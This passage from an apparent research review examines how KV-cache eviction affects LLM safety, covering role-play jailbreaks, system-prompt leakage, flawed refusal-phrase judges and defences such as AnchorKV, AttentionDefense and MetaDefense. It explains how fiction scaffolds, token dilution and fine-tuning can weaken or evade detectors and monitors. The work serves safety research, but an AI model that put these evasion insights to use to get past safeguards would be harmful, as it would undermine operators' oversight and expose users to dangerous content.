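Deleting tokens evenly from both instructions did not prevent leaks. K-Norm, a method that ranks tokens by the size of their keys, removed similar shares of each instruction but often deleted important tokens. When the researchers exempted the words that told the model not to disclose the prompt and how to decline, leakage fell at the same overall level of compression, with little effect on the other instruction.

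They also applied each eviction method separately to the two instructions, so that both lost the same share of tokens. On Llama 3, this improved a combined score for secrecy and instruction-following by 0.22 for StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few and the most recent tokens. The score improved by only 0.05 for SnapKV and 0.01 for H2O, and the H2O improvement was within its margin of error.

This experiment used ordinary instructions and a direct request for the system prompt, so it doesn't measure how often eviction leads to dangerous answers. But it does show a risk for RobustKV, which could delete tokens from the operator's safety instructions if it ranks the system prompt together with the user's text.

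*MetaDefense*'s tests, which didn't rely on refusal phrases, show no sign that eviction makes a model less safe. Adding RobustKV to RepNoise or Vaccine lowered every attack success rate. Evicting more than the fifth of tokens that RobustKV usually removes could have a different effect.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that compression can weaken refusals even when the cache keeps every token but stores the numbers less precisely.

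### Refusals without refusal phrases

*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different judges agree about a compressed model. Each prompt had safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, then a plain harmful request. The model answered 200 prompts twice, once with the full cache and once with about 30 per cent of it. In the main test, the eviction method ignored attention and kept the first four tokens and the end of the prompt.

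After compression, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 98.0 to 80.5 per cent. But the refusal rate measured by the HarmBench classifier went from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent, and a third judge, based on Llama-3.2-3B, also found almost no change. The model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions stayed at 50 per cent, so the drop in refusal phrases wasn't part of a general collapse in performance.

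A person then read the 56 replies on which the phrase search and the classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53 (94.6 per cent). Most were "soft refusals", in which the model declined to help without using a standard phrase. A second person checked 30 of these labels and agreed with 28.

With the compressed cache, 39 of the 200 replies lacked a refusal phrase, but the classifier labelled all but one of the 200 as refusals. A researcher using the phrase search would have reported that the ASR rose from 2.0 to 19.5 per cent, even though nearly all of the apparent successes were refusals.

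The gap between the judges depended heavily on the model, the prompts and the eviction method:

| Test | Refusals by phrase search, full → compressed | Refusals by classifier, full → compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, main test | 98.0% → 80.5% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no safety instructions | 99.0% → 79.0% | 99.5% → 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SnapKV | 98.0% → 98.0% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench prompts | 91.0% → 86.5% | 97.0% → 92.5% |
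| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% → 96.5% | 99.5% → 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.0% → 39.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |

The most striking result is for Llama-3.2-3B, where a phrase search would have put the ASR at 61 per cent after compression, although the classifier found no successful attacks. This model is from the same family as Ni and Lao's target but is smaller. Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran it and Qwen2.5-7B with their weights compressed to four bits. When they did the same to Qwen2.5-3B, refusal phrases still became less common, falling from 99.0 to 87.5 per cent.

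Refusal phrases fell by 20 points even when the prompt had no safety instructions, so losing those instructions doesn't explain the change in wording. The length of the filler mattered much more. Refusal phrases didn't change without filler, and fell by only 3 points with 512 tokens of it. Protecting the first 64 tokens instead of the first four raised the share of replies with refusal phrases from 80.5 to 87.5 per cent, and protecting 128 didn't raise it further.

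### Could the judge explain Ni and Lao's result?

These findings show that the type of judge Ni and Lao used can report a large loss of safety that didn't happen. The findings may not apply to their experiment, which used jailbreaks instead of plain requests and chose tokens by attention instead of position. SnapKV, which is closer to FastKV in how it chooses tokens, caused no change in refusal phrases on Qwen2.5-3B.

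Chen, Zhou and colleagues' main test also can't show whether dilution occurs, because dilution requires the model to lose part of the request. The request comes at the end of a prompt of more than 2,000 tokens, and the method keeps roughly the last 600, so it almost certainly keeps the whole request.

On the official HarmBench prompts, the refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0 to 92.5 per cent, a drop of nine replies out of 200 (p = 0.035). This is some evidence of a real loss of safety, but it was the only one of nine classifier comparisons to pass the usual 0.05 threshold. If compression had no effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 37 per cent of the time. The finding is a good reason to repeat the test with more prompts, but it is not strong evidence on its own.

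A second kind of error may be more relevant to jailbreaks. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models with two attacks, neither of which depends on role-play. They used GPT-4o to sort the replies into refusals, harmful answers and failed attempts, in which the model tries to comply but produces something incoherent, irrelevant or wrong.

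When Yang and colleagues compressed the cache with SnapKV or PyramidKV, a related method, refusals became less common, but the answers also became less harmful. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SnapKV lowered the average harmfulness rating for one attack from 2.92 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 5. The model's score on competition mathematics problems also fell, from 46.7 to 20.0 per cent. They conclude that compression made the model less able to carry out the request, not less willing.

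Both accounts could therefore be partly right about the same model. Evicting tokens might remove the model's reason to refuse, as Ni and Lao propose, while also preventing it from giving a useful harmful answer, as RobustKV's developers expect. Safety would then improve as measured by a content-based judge but decline as measured by a phrase search.

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Ni and Lao attacked. With SnapKV, its rate of failed attempts rose from 10.5 to 26.4 per cent for one attack and from 15.2 to 32.8 per cent for the other. Both rates more than doubled, although Yang and colleagues describe ordinary chat models as having no sharp rise. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 50 prompts or 150 replies per attack, so they may have been calculated using only the replies that weren't harmful. They can't simply be subtracted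 from Ni and Lao's success rates.

Ni and Lao's results suggest that failed answers can raise the ASR they measured. At the strongest settings of their remedy, the ASR rose again and eventually exceeded that of unmodified FastKV. They attribute this to stock replies, which a content-based judge would not count as successful attacks.

If every success with the full cache was genuine, false successes would cancel the reported increases if they made up 13 per cent of those counted under FastKV in the self-attack, and 53 per cent in the transfer attack. The first figure is easy to believe, so the self-attack is weak evidence that eviction made the model less safe. In the transfer attack, most of the apparent successes would have to be refusals or useless answers. That happened in the Llama-3.2-3B test, but a real jailbreak should produce more genuine successes than a plain request, so the transfer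 result is harder to dismiss.

Researchers could answer much of this question without a new attack by running a content-based classifier on the replies Ni and Lao collected. Testing dilution itself would also require recording which request tokens FastKV kept and checking whether new harmful answers came mainly from prompts that had lost part of the request.

### Role-play on a compressed cache

Ni and Lao's experiment doesn't separate role-play from other AdvPrompter prompts, so it can't show whether compression makes role-play more dangerous. Ma and colleagues' tests of SnapKV with ReNeLLM's scenarios address that question more directly. In those tests, the attacks succeeded less often as SnapKV deleted more of the prompt, according to a judge that scored the content of the replies.

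The findings in Gupta's 2025 report, *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression*, are closer to those of Ni and Lao. According to Chen, Zhou and colleagues, Gupta found that eviction reduced safety and that protecting the safety policy's tokens from eviction helped. Their summary includes no result for role-play.

Without direct measurements, the effect on role-play jailbreaks can only be inferred, but it probably depends on where the request's tokens rank. Suppose a 15-token request sits inside a 285-token story, and a compressor keeps 75 of the 300 tokens. If the request's tokens all rank near the top, all 225 deleted tokens come from the story. The model then has the full evidence for refusing and much less of the fiction that discouraged refusal. If they all rank near the bottom, the compressor deletes the request, which is what RobustKV is designed to do. Dilution becomes likely only when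 some of the request's tokens rank high and others rank low.

Ni and Lao's two concerns therefore apply to different prompts. A role-play that raises attention to the whole request would defeat RobustKV, but it would also protect the request from dilution. RobustKV would work well against a role-play that lowers attention to the request, but the same prompt could be dangerous under a compressor that removes only part of the request.

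A story that spreads the harmful goal across its plot may be the most prone to dilution. If eviction deletes the passages with the most openly harmful words, it may remove the clearest cues for refusal but leave enough of the plot for the model to continue the story.

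## What other signals can find a harmful request inside a role-play?

The lowest published attack success rates for role-play come from defences that test whether a model recognises the prompt as harmful, without using attention rank. Two of these defences let through fewer than 1 per cent of attacks that used one role-play template. Other defences reshape attention, monitor the system prompt, alter the text or score the stored keys. Few of them have separate published results for role-play, so the evidence that they work against it is mostly indirect.

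### Sharpening attention

Attention Sharpening, by Hu and colleagues, keeps every token and widens the gaps between attention scores. As the model writes its answer, the defence divides the dot product for each prompt token by a temperature *T* below 1 before applying the softmax function:

$$\alpha_i' = A\,\frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_i / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(q \cdot k_j / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}$$

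Here *A* is the total attention that the prompt's tokens received before the change, and *α<sub>i</sub>′* is the new score of token *i*. Multiplying by *A* keeps that total the same, so the defence only moves attention among the prompt's tokens.

The effect is strong even in the three-token prompt from the first section, with its scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
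|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.918 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | Below 0.001 |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the lowest-ranked token loses almost all its influence. At low temperatures the defence therefore resembles eviction, except that the token stays in the cache. (In later layers the order can change too, because the altered outputs produce new queries and keys.)

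If role-play makes the harmful request rank higher than the scaffold, as Ni and Lao suggest, sharpening should give the request more attention and make a refusal more likely. If the scaffold ranks higher, sharpening takes attention away from the request, much as eviction would. Extra attention might not restore the refusal when a fiction works by changing how the model interprets the request, and it might even keep the answer on topic.

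Hu and colleagues compared their defence with two others. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak and shrinks their input vectors. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. They tested the defences on GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaks that had worked without a defence.

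| Defence | Mean ASR | Win rate on harmless prompts | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 83.2% | None |
| Attention Sharpening | 0.51 | 80.7% | None |
| Token Highlighter | 0.48 | 82.9% | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothLLM | 0.29 | 66.1% | 20 copies of each prompt |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers. Attention Sharpening lowered the win rate by 2.4 points on average, and by 3.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both safety and quality, so sharpening's main advantage is that it needs no gradients and no extra memory.

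SmoothLLM appeared to lose a lot of quality in a comparison that wasn't quite even. Hu and colleagues tried to match the other defences' ASR to that of their own, but the mildest SmoothLLM setting they tested still stopped many more attacks than their defence did. A gentler setting might have preserved more quality. Results also varied between models. Attention Sharpening left an ASR of 0.28 on Gemma2-9B and 0.75 on Mistral-7B.

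These averages include PAIR and AutoDAN prompts, some of which use fiction, but the results aren't broken down by attack. Sharpening stops about half of the jailbreaks in this mixed set, but the rate for role-play could be much higher or lower.

Hu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker by running GCG against models that already had the defence, so the attack could optimise its suffix to get around it. The average ASR fell from 0.42 without sharpening to 0.34 at a temperature of 0.4 and 0.23 at 0.2. Most of the improvement was in the weaker models, and on Qwen2.5-7B the ASR fell from 0.63 to 0.11. This is useful evidence about optimised suffixes, but an attacker writing fiction would change the prompt in different ways.

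### Attention to the system prompt

A role-play has to override the model's standing instructions whether or not the request ranks high. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) treats this override as a warning sign. It puts a short safety instruction in the system prompt of a small language model, adds the user's message and has the model produce one token. It then records how much attention each head in the last layer gives to each word of the safety instruction.

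With 20 tokens in the system prompt and 32 heads, this gives 640 numbers. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, uses these numbers to label the message as a jailbreak or harmless. The small model's own answer doesn't matter, and a larger model can answer the messages labelled harmless.

Siska and Sankaran trained the classifier on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless prompts. They tested it on 269 known jailbreaks from public forums and similar sources, 577 new ones written by a group of language models, and 2,000 harmless questions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For every method, they set the threshold so that more than 99 per cent of alarms were correct.

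| Detector | Known jailbreaks | New jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Classifier using OpenAI text embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At that precision, an F1 score of 0.86 means the detector caught about 76 per cent of jailbreaks. The embedding classifier, which uses only the meaning of the text, caught about half the new ones. Attention to the system prompt therefore seems to generalise better to unfamiliar attacks. GPT-4 with safety training did better still, but it is a far larger model.

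Siska and Sankaran give no separate score for role-play, and one is hard to estimate because the harmless prompts in their test set are short factual questions, such as the age of an actor. Jailbreaks are often long and conversational, and a long message leaves less attention for the system prompt even when the message is harmless. Normalising the scores within each head may remove some of this effect. But without harmless stories and games in the test, we can't tell whether the detector responds only to attacks or also to elaborate prompts in general.

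The signal also depends on the model and the instruction. Phi-2 gave much better results than Phi-3.5-mini, even though only Phi-3.5-mini has had safety training. An operator who changes the safety instruction has to generate the training data again. Because the detector labels the whole message, it can block a role-play but can't show where the harmful request is.

### Defences that work on the text

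Many defences filter or alter the prompt without looking inside the model. In an August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested six of them against fluent jailbreaks. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what assumption about attacks each defence relies on and how they expected the defence to fail if that assumption was wrong.

Five of the defences were tested on the same 100 single-message prompts with six open models. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the table shows results for the other two, followed by the mean for all six.

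| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filtering | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

No defence protected both vulnerable models well. In its developers' tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1 per cent, because changing a few characters ruins a finely tuned suffix. But a story with a few spelling mistakes still means the same thing. On Phi-4, SmoothLLM seems to have raised the attack success rate by 14 points, perhaps because the damaged text looked less like the requests the model had learned to refuse. This increase has a *p*-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence when the table contains so many comparisons.

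Semantic Smoothing paraphrases or summarises the prompt several times and takes a vote. This breaks up gibberish but preserves the meaning of ordinary language, which role-play jailbreaks rely on. Perplexity filtering checks for improbable text, but none of the 3,000 records crossed its perplexity threshold. The lower attack success rate on Phi-4 must therefore have another cause, such as a secondary rule in the filter or variation between runs.

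Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left, to try to uncover a plain harmful request. Pratap and colleagues deleted 10, 30 and 50 per cent of each prompt, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average. The mean attack success rate (ASR) was 13.2 per cent for all three amounts. The harmful content often ran through the whole prompt, so no single cut exposed it.

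Those figures also imply an average prompt of about 396 tokens, of which RobustKV would evict about 79, more than enough to cover a short request in one block. The audit didn't test RobustKV, which chooses tokens by attention and can evict them from anywhere in the prompt, so Erase-and-Check's failure doesn't imply that RobustKV would fail.

Self-Denoised Smoothing gives a better hint of how eviction might affect fictional prompts. It hides a random 30 per cent of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps and takes a vote over seven versions. This halved the ASR on Granite 4.1, a change too large to attribute to chance, but the 12-point rise on Phi-4 could be chance. Pratap and colleagues argue that the visible part of a persona prompt often gives the model enough context to rebuild the rest. RobustKV doesn't have the model restore what was deleted, but the model could still infer a missing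 detail from the surrounding story.

Some of the smaller changes in the audit are hard to interpret. With Erase-and-Check, the ASR on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11 per cent. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse, so this increase probably comes from variation between runs or from the way the audit implemented or scored the defence. Eleven of the 30 combinations of model and defence had a higher ASR than the model alone, but not every one of these increases is evidence that the defence did harm.

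The sixth defence, Sequential Monitors, tracks a whole conversation for signs that it is becoming harmful. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 four-turn conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. The attacks succeeded in 42.1 per cent of them. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1 per cent of the successful attacks and 15.1 per cent of the others, so its alarms didn't help to tell them apart. The monitor's developers had reported a 93 per cent defence rate on their own benchmark, where the individual steps were more suspicious. Pratap and colleagues also had to choose their own rule for combining evidence across turns, because the developers hadn't specified one.

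In this audit, Pratap and colleagues used public prompts without adapting them to the target or its defences, so the defences' weak results are more worrying than they would be against an expert attacker. However, they didn't separate the results by type of attack, so there is no failure rate for role-play alone.

### A harm direction in the keys

AnchorKV uses a signal closer to the meaning of the request. Ni and Lao modify FastKV to make tokens whose keys look harmful less likely to stay in the cache. They first measure what harmful keys look like in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

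For this they use 312 AdvBench requests and a matching set of harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, wrote the harmless versions by keeping the form of each request and reversing its purpose. A request for a script that exploits a security flaw, for example, became a request for one that repairs it. Ni and Lao average the keys over all the tokens in each prompt *p*, which gives *φ*(*p*), and then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one:

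$$v = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\,\phi(p) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi(p)$$

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of keys, with a separate part for each of the *H* key-value heads. A token's harm score measures how far its key *K<sub>t</sub>* points in that direction, averaged over the heads:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} K_t^{(j)} \cdot \hat{v}^{(j)}$$

The hat means that Ni and Lao scaled each part of *v* to length one. In a test on 104 new harmful requests and 104 harmless ones, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a higher average score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6 per cent of the time.

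AnchorKV then lowers a token's importance according to its harm score:

$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar{a}\,\max(h_t - \theta,\,0)$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the importance that FastKV assigns from attention, *ā* is the average importance, *θ* is a threshold halfway between the scores of typical harmful and harmless prompts, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The median harmful prompt scores about 0.33 above the threshold. For a token with that score, the penalty would lower its importance by about a third of the average when *λ* is 1, and by about 3.3 times the average when *λ* is 10. Few tokens would have enough importance from attention alone to be kept after the larger penalty.

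The next table gives the results on AdvPrompter attacks and the average score on LongBench, a set of 16 long-document tasks. With a full cache, the LongBench score was 49.2.

| Penalty strength | ASR | LongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.6 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.6 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.8 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.7 |

The attack success rate stayed between 0.13 and 0.17 for penalty strengths from 1 to 30, so an operator wouldn't need to tune the penalty precisely. At very high strengths, AnchorKV deletes so much useful text that the model gives stock replies, which the refusal-phrase judge can count as successful attacks. All the figures come from one random seed.

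AdvPrompter was the only attack in the test. Ni and Lao built the harm direction from plain AdvBench requests and tested it on other requests from the same collection. They list tests on other collections as the most useful next step. Role-play would be a hard test because a token's key depends on the text before it, so a fictional introduction could move the key of a harmful word away from the direction they measured. The near-perfect separation also applies to averages over whole prompts, so it doesn't show that AnchorKV can pick out 15 harmful tokens in a long story.

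AnchorKV's harm score is also less independent of attention rank than the method's description suggests. To protect the main content of the prompt, AnchorKV exempts the first four tokens and the 30 per cent with the highest attention from its penalty. If role-play drew enough attention to a harmful request to put it in that top 30 per cent, the request would escape the penalty completely. Ni and Lao expect the same kind of prompt to defeat RobustKV.

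The published settings can also stop AnchorKV's penalty from changing which tokens are kept. Suppose FastKV keeps 25 tokens of a 100-token prompt, including the last 8, which it always keeps. It must choose the other 17 from the remaining 92. AnchorKV exempts the 28 of those 92 with the most attention from its penalty, so the top 17 keep their original scores. The penalty can only lower the scores of the other tokens, so AnchorKV would choose the same tokens as FastKV however strong the penalty is.

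The same reasoning applies whenever the share kept is 30 per cent or less. Ni and Lao kept 25 per cent in their first experiment but don't restate the figure for the penalty tests. Because ASR fell so much in those tests, they must have kept more tokens, used a smaller exemption or run code that differs from the formulas. Until it is clear which, it is hard to say how AnchorKV would treat a request of any given rank. If the system kept 40 tokens of the same prompt, the penalty could affect only 4 of the 32 places FastKV must fill.

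### Attention heads that still respond to harm

A detector that measures the model's reaction to a prompt doesn't need to decide which tokens to delete. Yin and colleagues built one after finding the attention heads described earlier, which stay active during a successful jailbreak.

A head counted as sensitive to harm if its contributions to refusal for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than half. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 118 of the 416 heads examined met this test. When a jailbreak succeeded, 21 of the 118 became much weaker, 80 changed relatively little and 17 responded more strongly. Most of the harm-sensitive heads were therefore still active when the model gave a harmful answer.

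The scaffold weakened some heads and strengthened others, while the request's own tokens contributed about equally to both groups. Part of the surviving signal therefore comes from the scaffold rather than the request inside it. This helps a detector catch attacks, but it is unclear how the detector would treat harmless fiction written in a similar style.

The detector takes readings from the parts of the model that best separate harmful and harmless examples, standardises them and combines the strongest. The detector flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. This method processes the prompt once and doesn't require training a new classifier, but it does need labelled examples to choose the readings.

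Yin and colleagues tested the detector on ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With Llama-3-8B, it reached an average F1 score of 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe text. The detector sometimes performed far better than a model's own refusals. On SALAD-Bench, one of the attack datasets, counting Gemma-2B's refusals as detections gave an F1 score of 0.270, while using its internal activity gave 0.976.

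Other results were weaker. With Llama-2-7B the average was 0.752, and on HarmBench's jailbreak prompts the detector did worse than that model's own refusals (0.797 compared with 0.832). The attack datasets probably include role-play, but it isn't scored separately. The best reason to expect the method to work on role-play is that, in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, the difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request itself even when the fiction had stopped the model from refusing.

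An attacker may find this signal harder to suppress than attention rank. To give a useful answer, a model has to represent what the user is asking for, and that representation may be difficult to separate from a recognition of harm. In principle, though, a model could represent the topic of a request accurately and still misclassify its purpose. A fiction that presents a dangerous act as rescue work might cause this error.

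### Asking the model to judge

*MetaDefense* uses the separation, mentioned earlier, between harmful and harmless prompts in a model's internal representations. It first tries a separate classifier, in which a language model encodes the prompt and a small final layer labels it. The classifier was trained on harmful requests without any scaffold and on ordinary instructions, then tested on templates it hadn't seen.

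| Type of prompt | Llama-2-7B encoder | Qwen2.5-3B encoder | Llama-3.2-3B encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Refusal suppression | 0.9% | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Prefix injection | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Direct request | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The figures are attack success rates. The classifier had never seen the role-play text in training, yet it missed at most 0.6 per cent of the harmful requests inside it, so the fiction did little to hide them, at least with this template. However, an operator has to keep a second language model in memory.

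MetaDefense, the method that the paper goes on to propose, uses one model for both jobs. Before releasing the model to customers, the developer trains it to answer a short question about whether a query is harmful. When a prompt arrives, the system works as follows:

1. It processes the prompt and adds the question about the query.
2. It compares the model's probabilities for the words "harmful" and "harmless". If "harmful" is more likely, the system refuses.
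3. Otherwise, the model begins its answer, and after a certain number of tokens the system asks the same question about the partial answer.
4. If the partial answer seems harmful, the system stops and adds a safety message. If not, the model continues until the next check.

The interval between checks is the model's probability for "harmless" multiplied by a constant. The developers suggest 32, so the model writes 32 tokens before the next check if the probability is 1, and about 16 if it is close to 0.5. An answer of 320 tokens therefore needs between 10 and 20 checks, including the one on the query. Each check reuses the KV cache, so the system doesn't process the whole prompt again.

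The later checks are particularly relevant to role-play. If the harmful goal is spread through a plot, the prompt may have no single passage that looks dangerous, but the answer has to state the dangerous content at some point. Checking the answer also avoids having to decide which part of a story is the request. The protection is incomplete because the user has already received the text written before the system stops, and a few dozen tokens can contain a key fact.

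MetaDefense had an ASR of 0.3 per cent against role-play on Llama-2-7B after an attacker had fine-tuned the model on data that included harmful examples. The same paper reports 31.7 per cent for RobustKV, but on the chat version of the model, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. MetaDefense's result is very strong, but it comes from the method's own developers and uses the same role-play prompt as their RobustKV test. That prompt is probably one of the easier ones to recognise because it states the request verbatim after a short scaffold.

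The developers' comparison of internal representations is also limited by its harmless examples, which were mathematics problems, film-review sentences and news items. These differ from a harmful request in subject and style as well as intent. A harder comparison would put a harmful request and a harmless one inside the same story.

### How the defences compare

The table lists the signal each defence uses and the evidence that it works on role-play. The last column covers attacks that take the defence into account.

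| Defence | Signal | Result for role-play | Main cost | Test against an adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Sharpening | Relative attention within the prompt | No separate result | 2.4 points of answer quality | GCG, with ASR down from 0.42 to 0.23 |
| AttentionDefense | Attention to the safety instruction | No separate result | A second, small model | None reported |
| The five text defences in the single-message audit | Wording or form of the prompt | Mixed with other fluent attacks, with mean ASR of 10.7% to 16.0% | Extra copies or checks for most | None, by design |
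| AnchorKV | Direction of the keys, with high-attention tokens exempt | Not tested | 1.1 LongBench points at strength 10 | None reported |
| Head-based detector | Activity of harm-sensitive heads | No separate result | Access to the model's internals | Existing jailbreak datasets |
| MetaDefense | The model's judgement of the query and answer | 0.3% on one template | Training and repeated checks | Fine-tuning, not aimed at the judging step |

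The success rates can't be compared directly, because Hu and colleagues used only prompts that had already worked, whereas most of the models in the audit refused everything even without a defence. An ASR of 0.51 in one test may therefore represent more protection than 11 per cent in the other.

Fine-tuning is a serious test of MetaDefense because the attacker changes the same model that does the judging. A customer who knew about the judging question might try to train the model to answer it wrongly. An attacker who can only write prompts has fewer options, and would need a story that looks harmless in both the prompt and the resulting answer.

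For an operator whose users enjoy fiction, the false-alarm rate may matter as much as the ASR. Suppose one role-play prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99 per cent of harmful prompts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 99 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false. Tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts don't reveal this problem. Chowdhury and colleagues' matched pairs, which place a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic in the same scaffold, would be a good way to measure the false-alarm rate.
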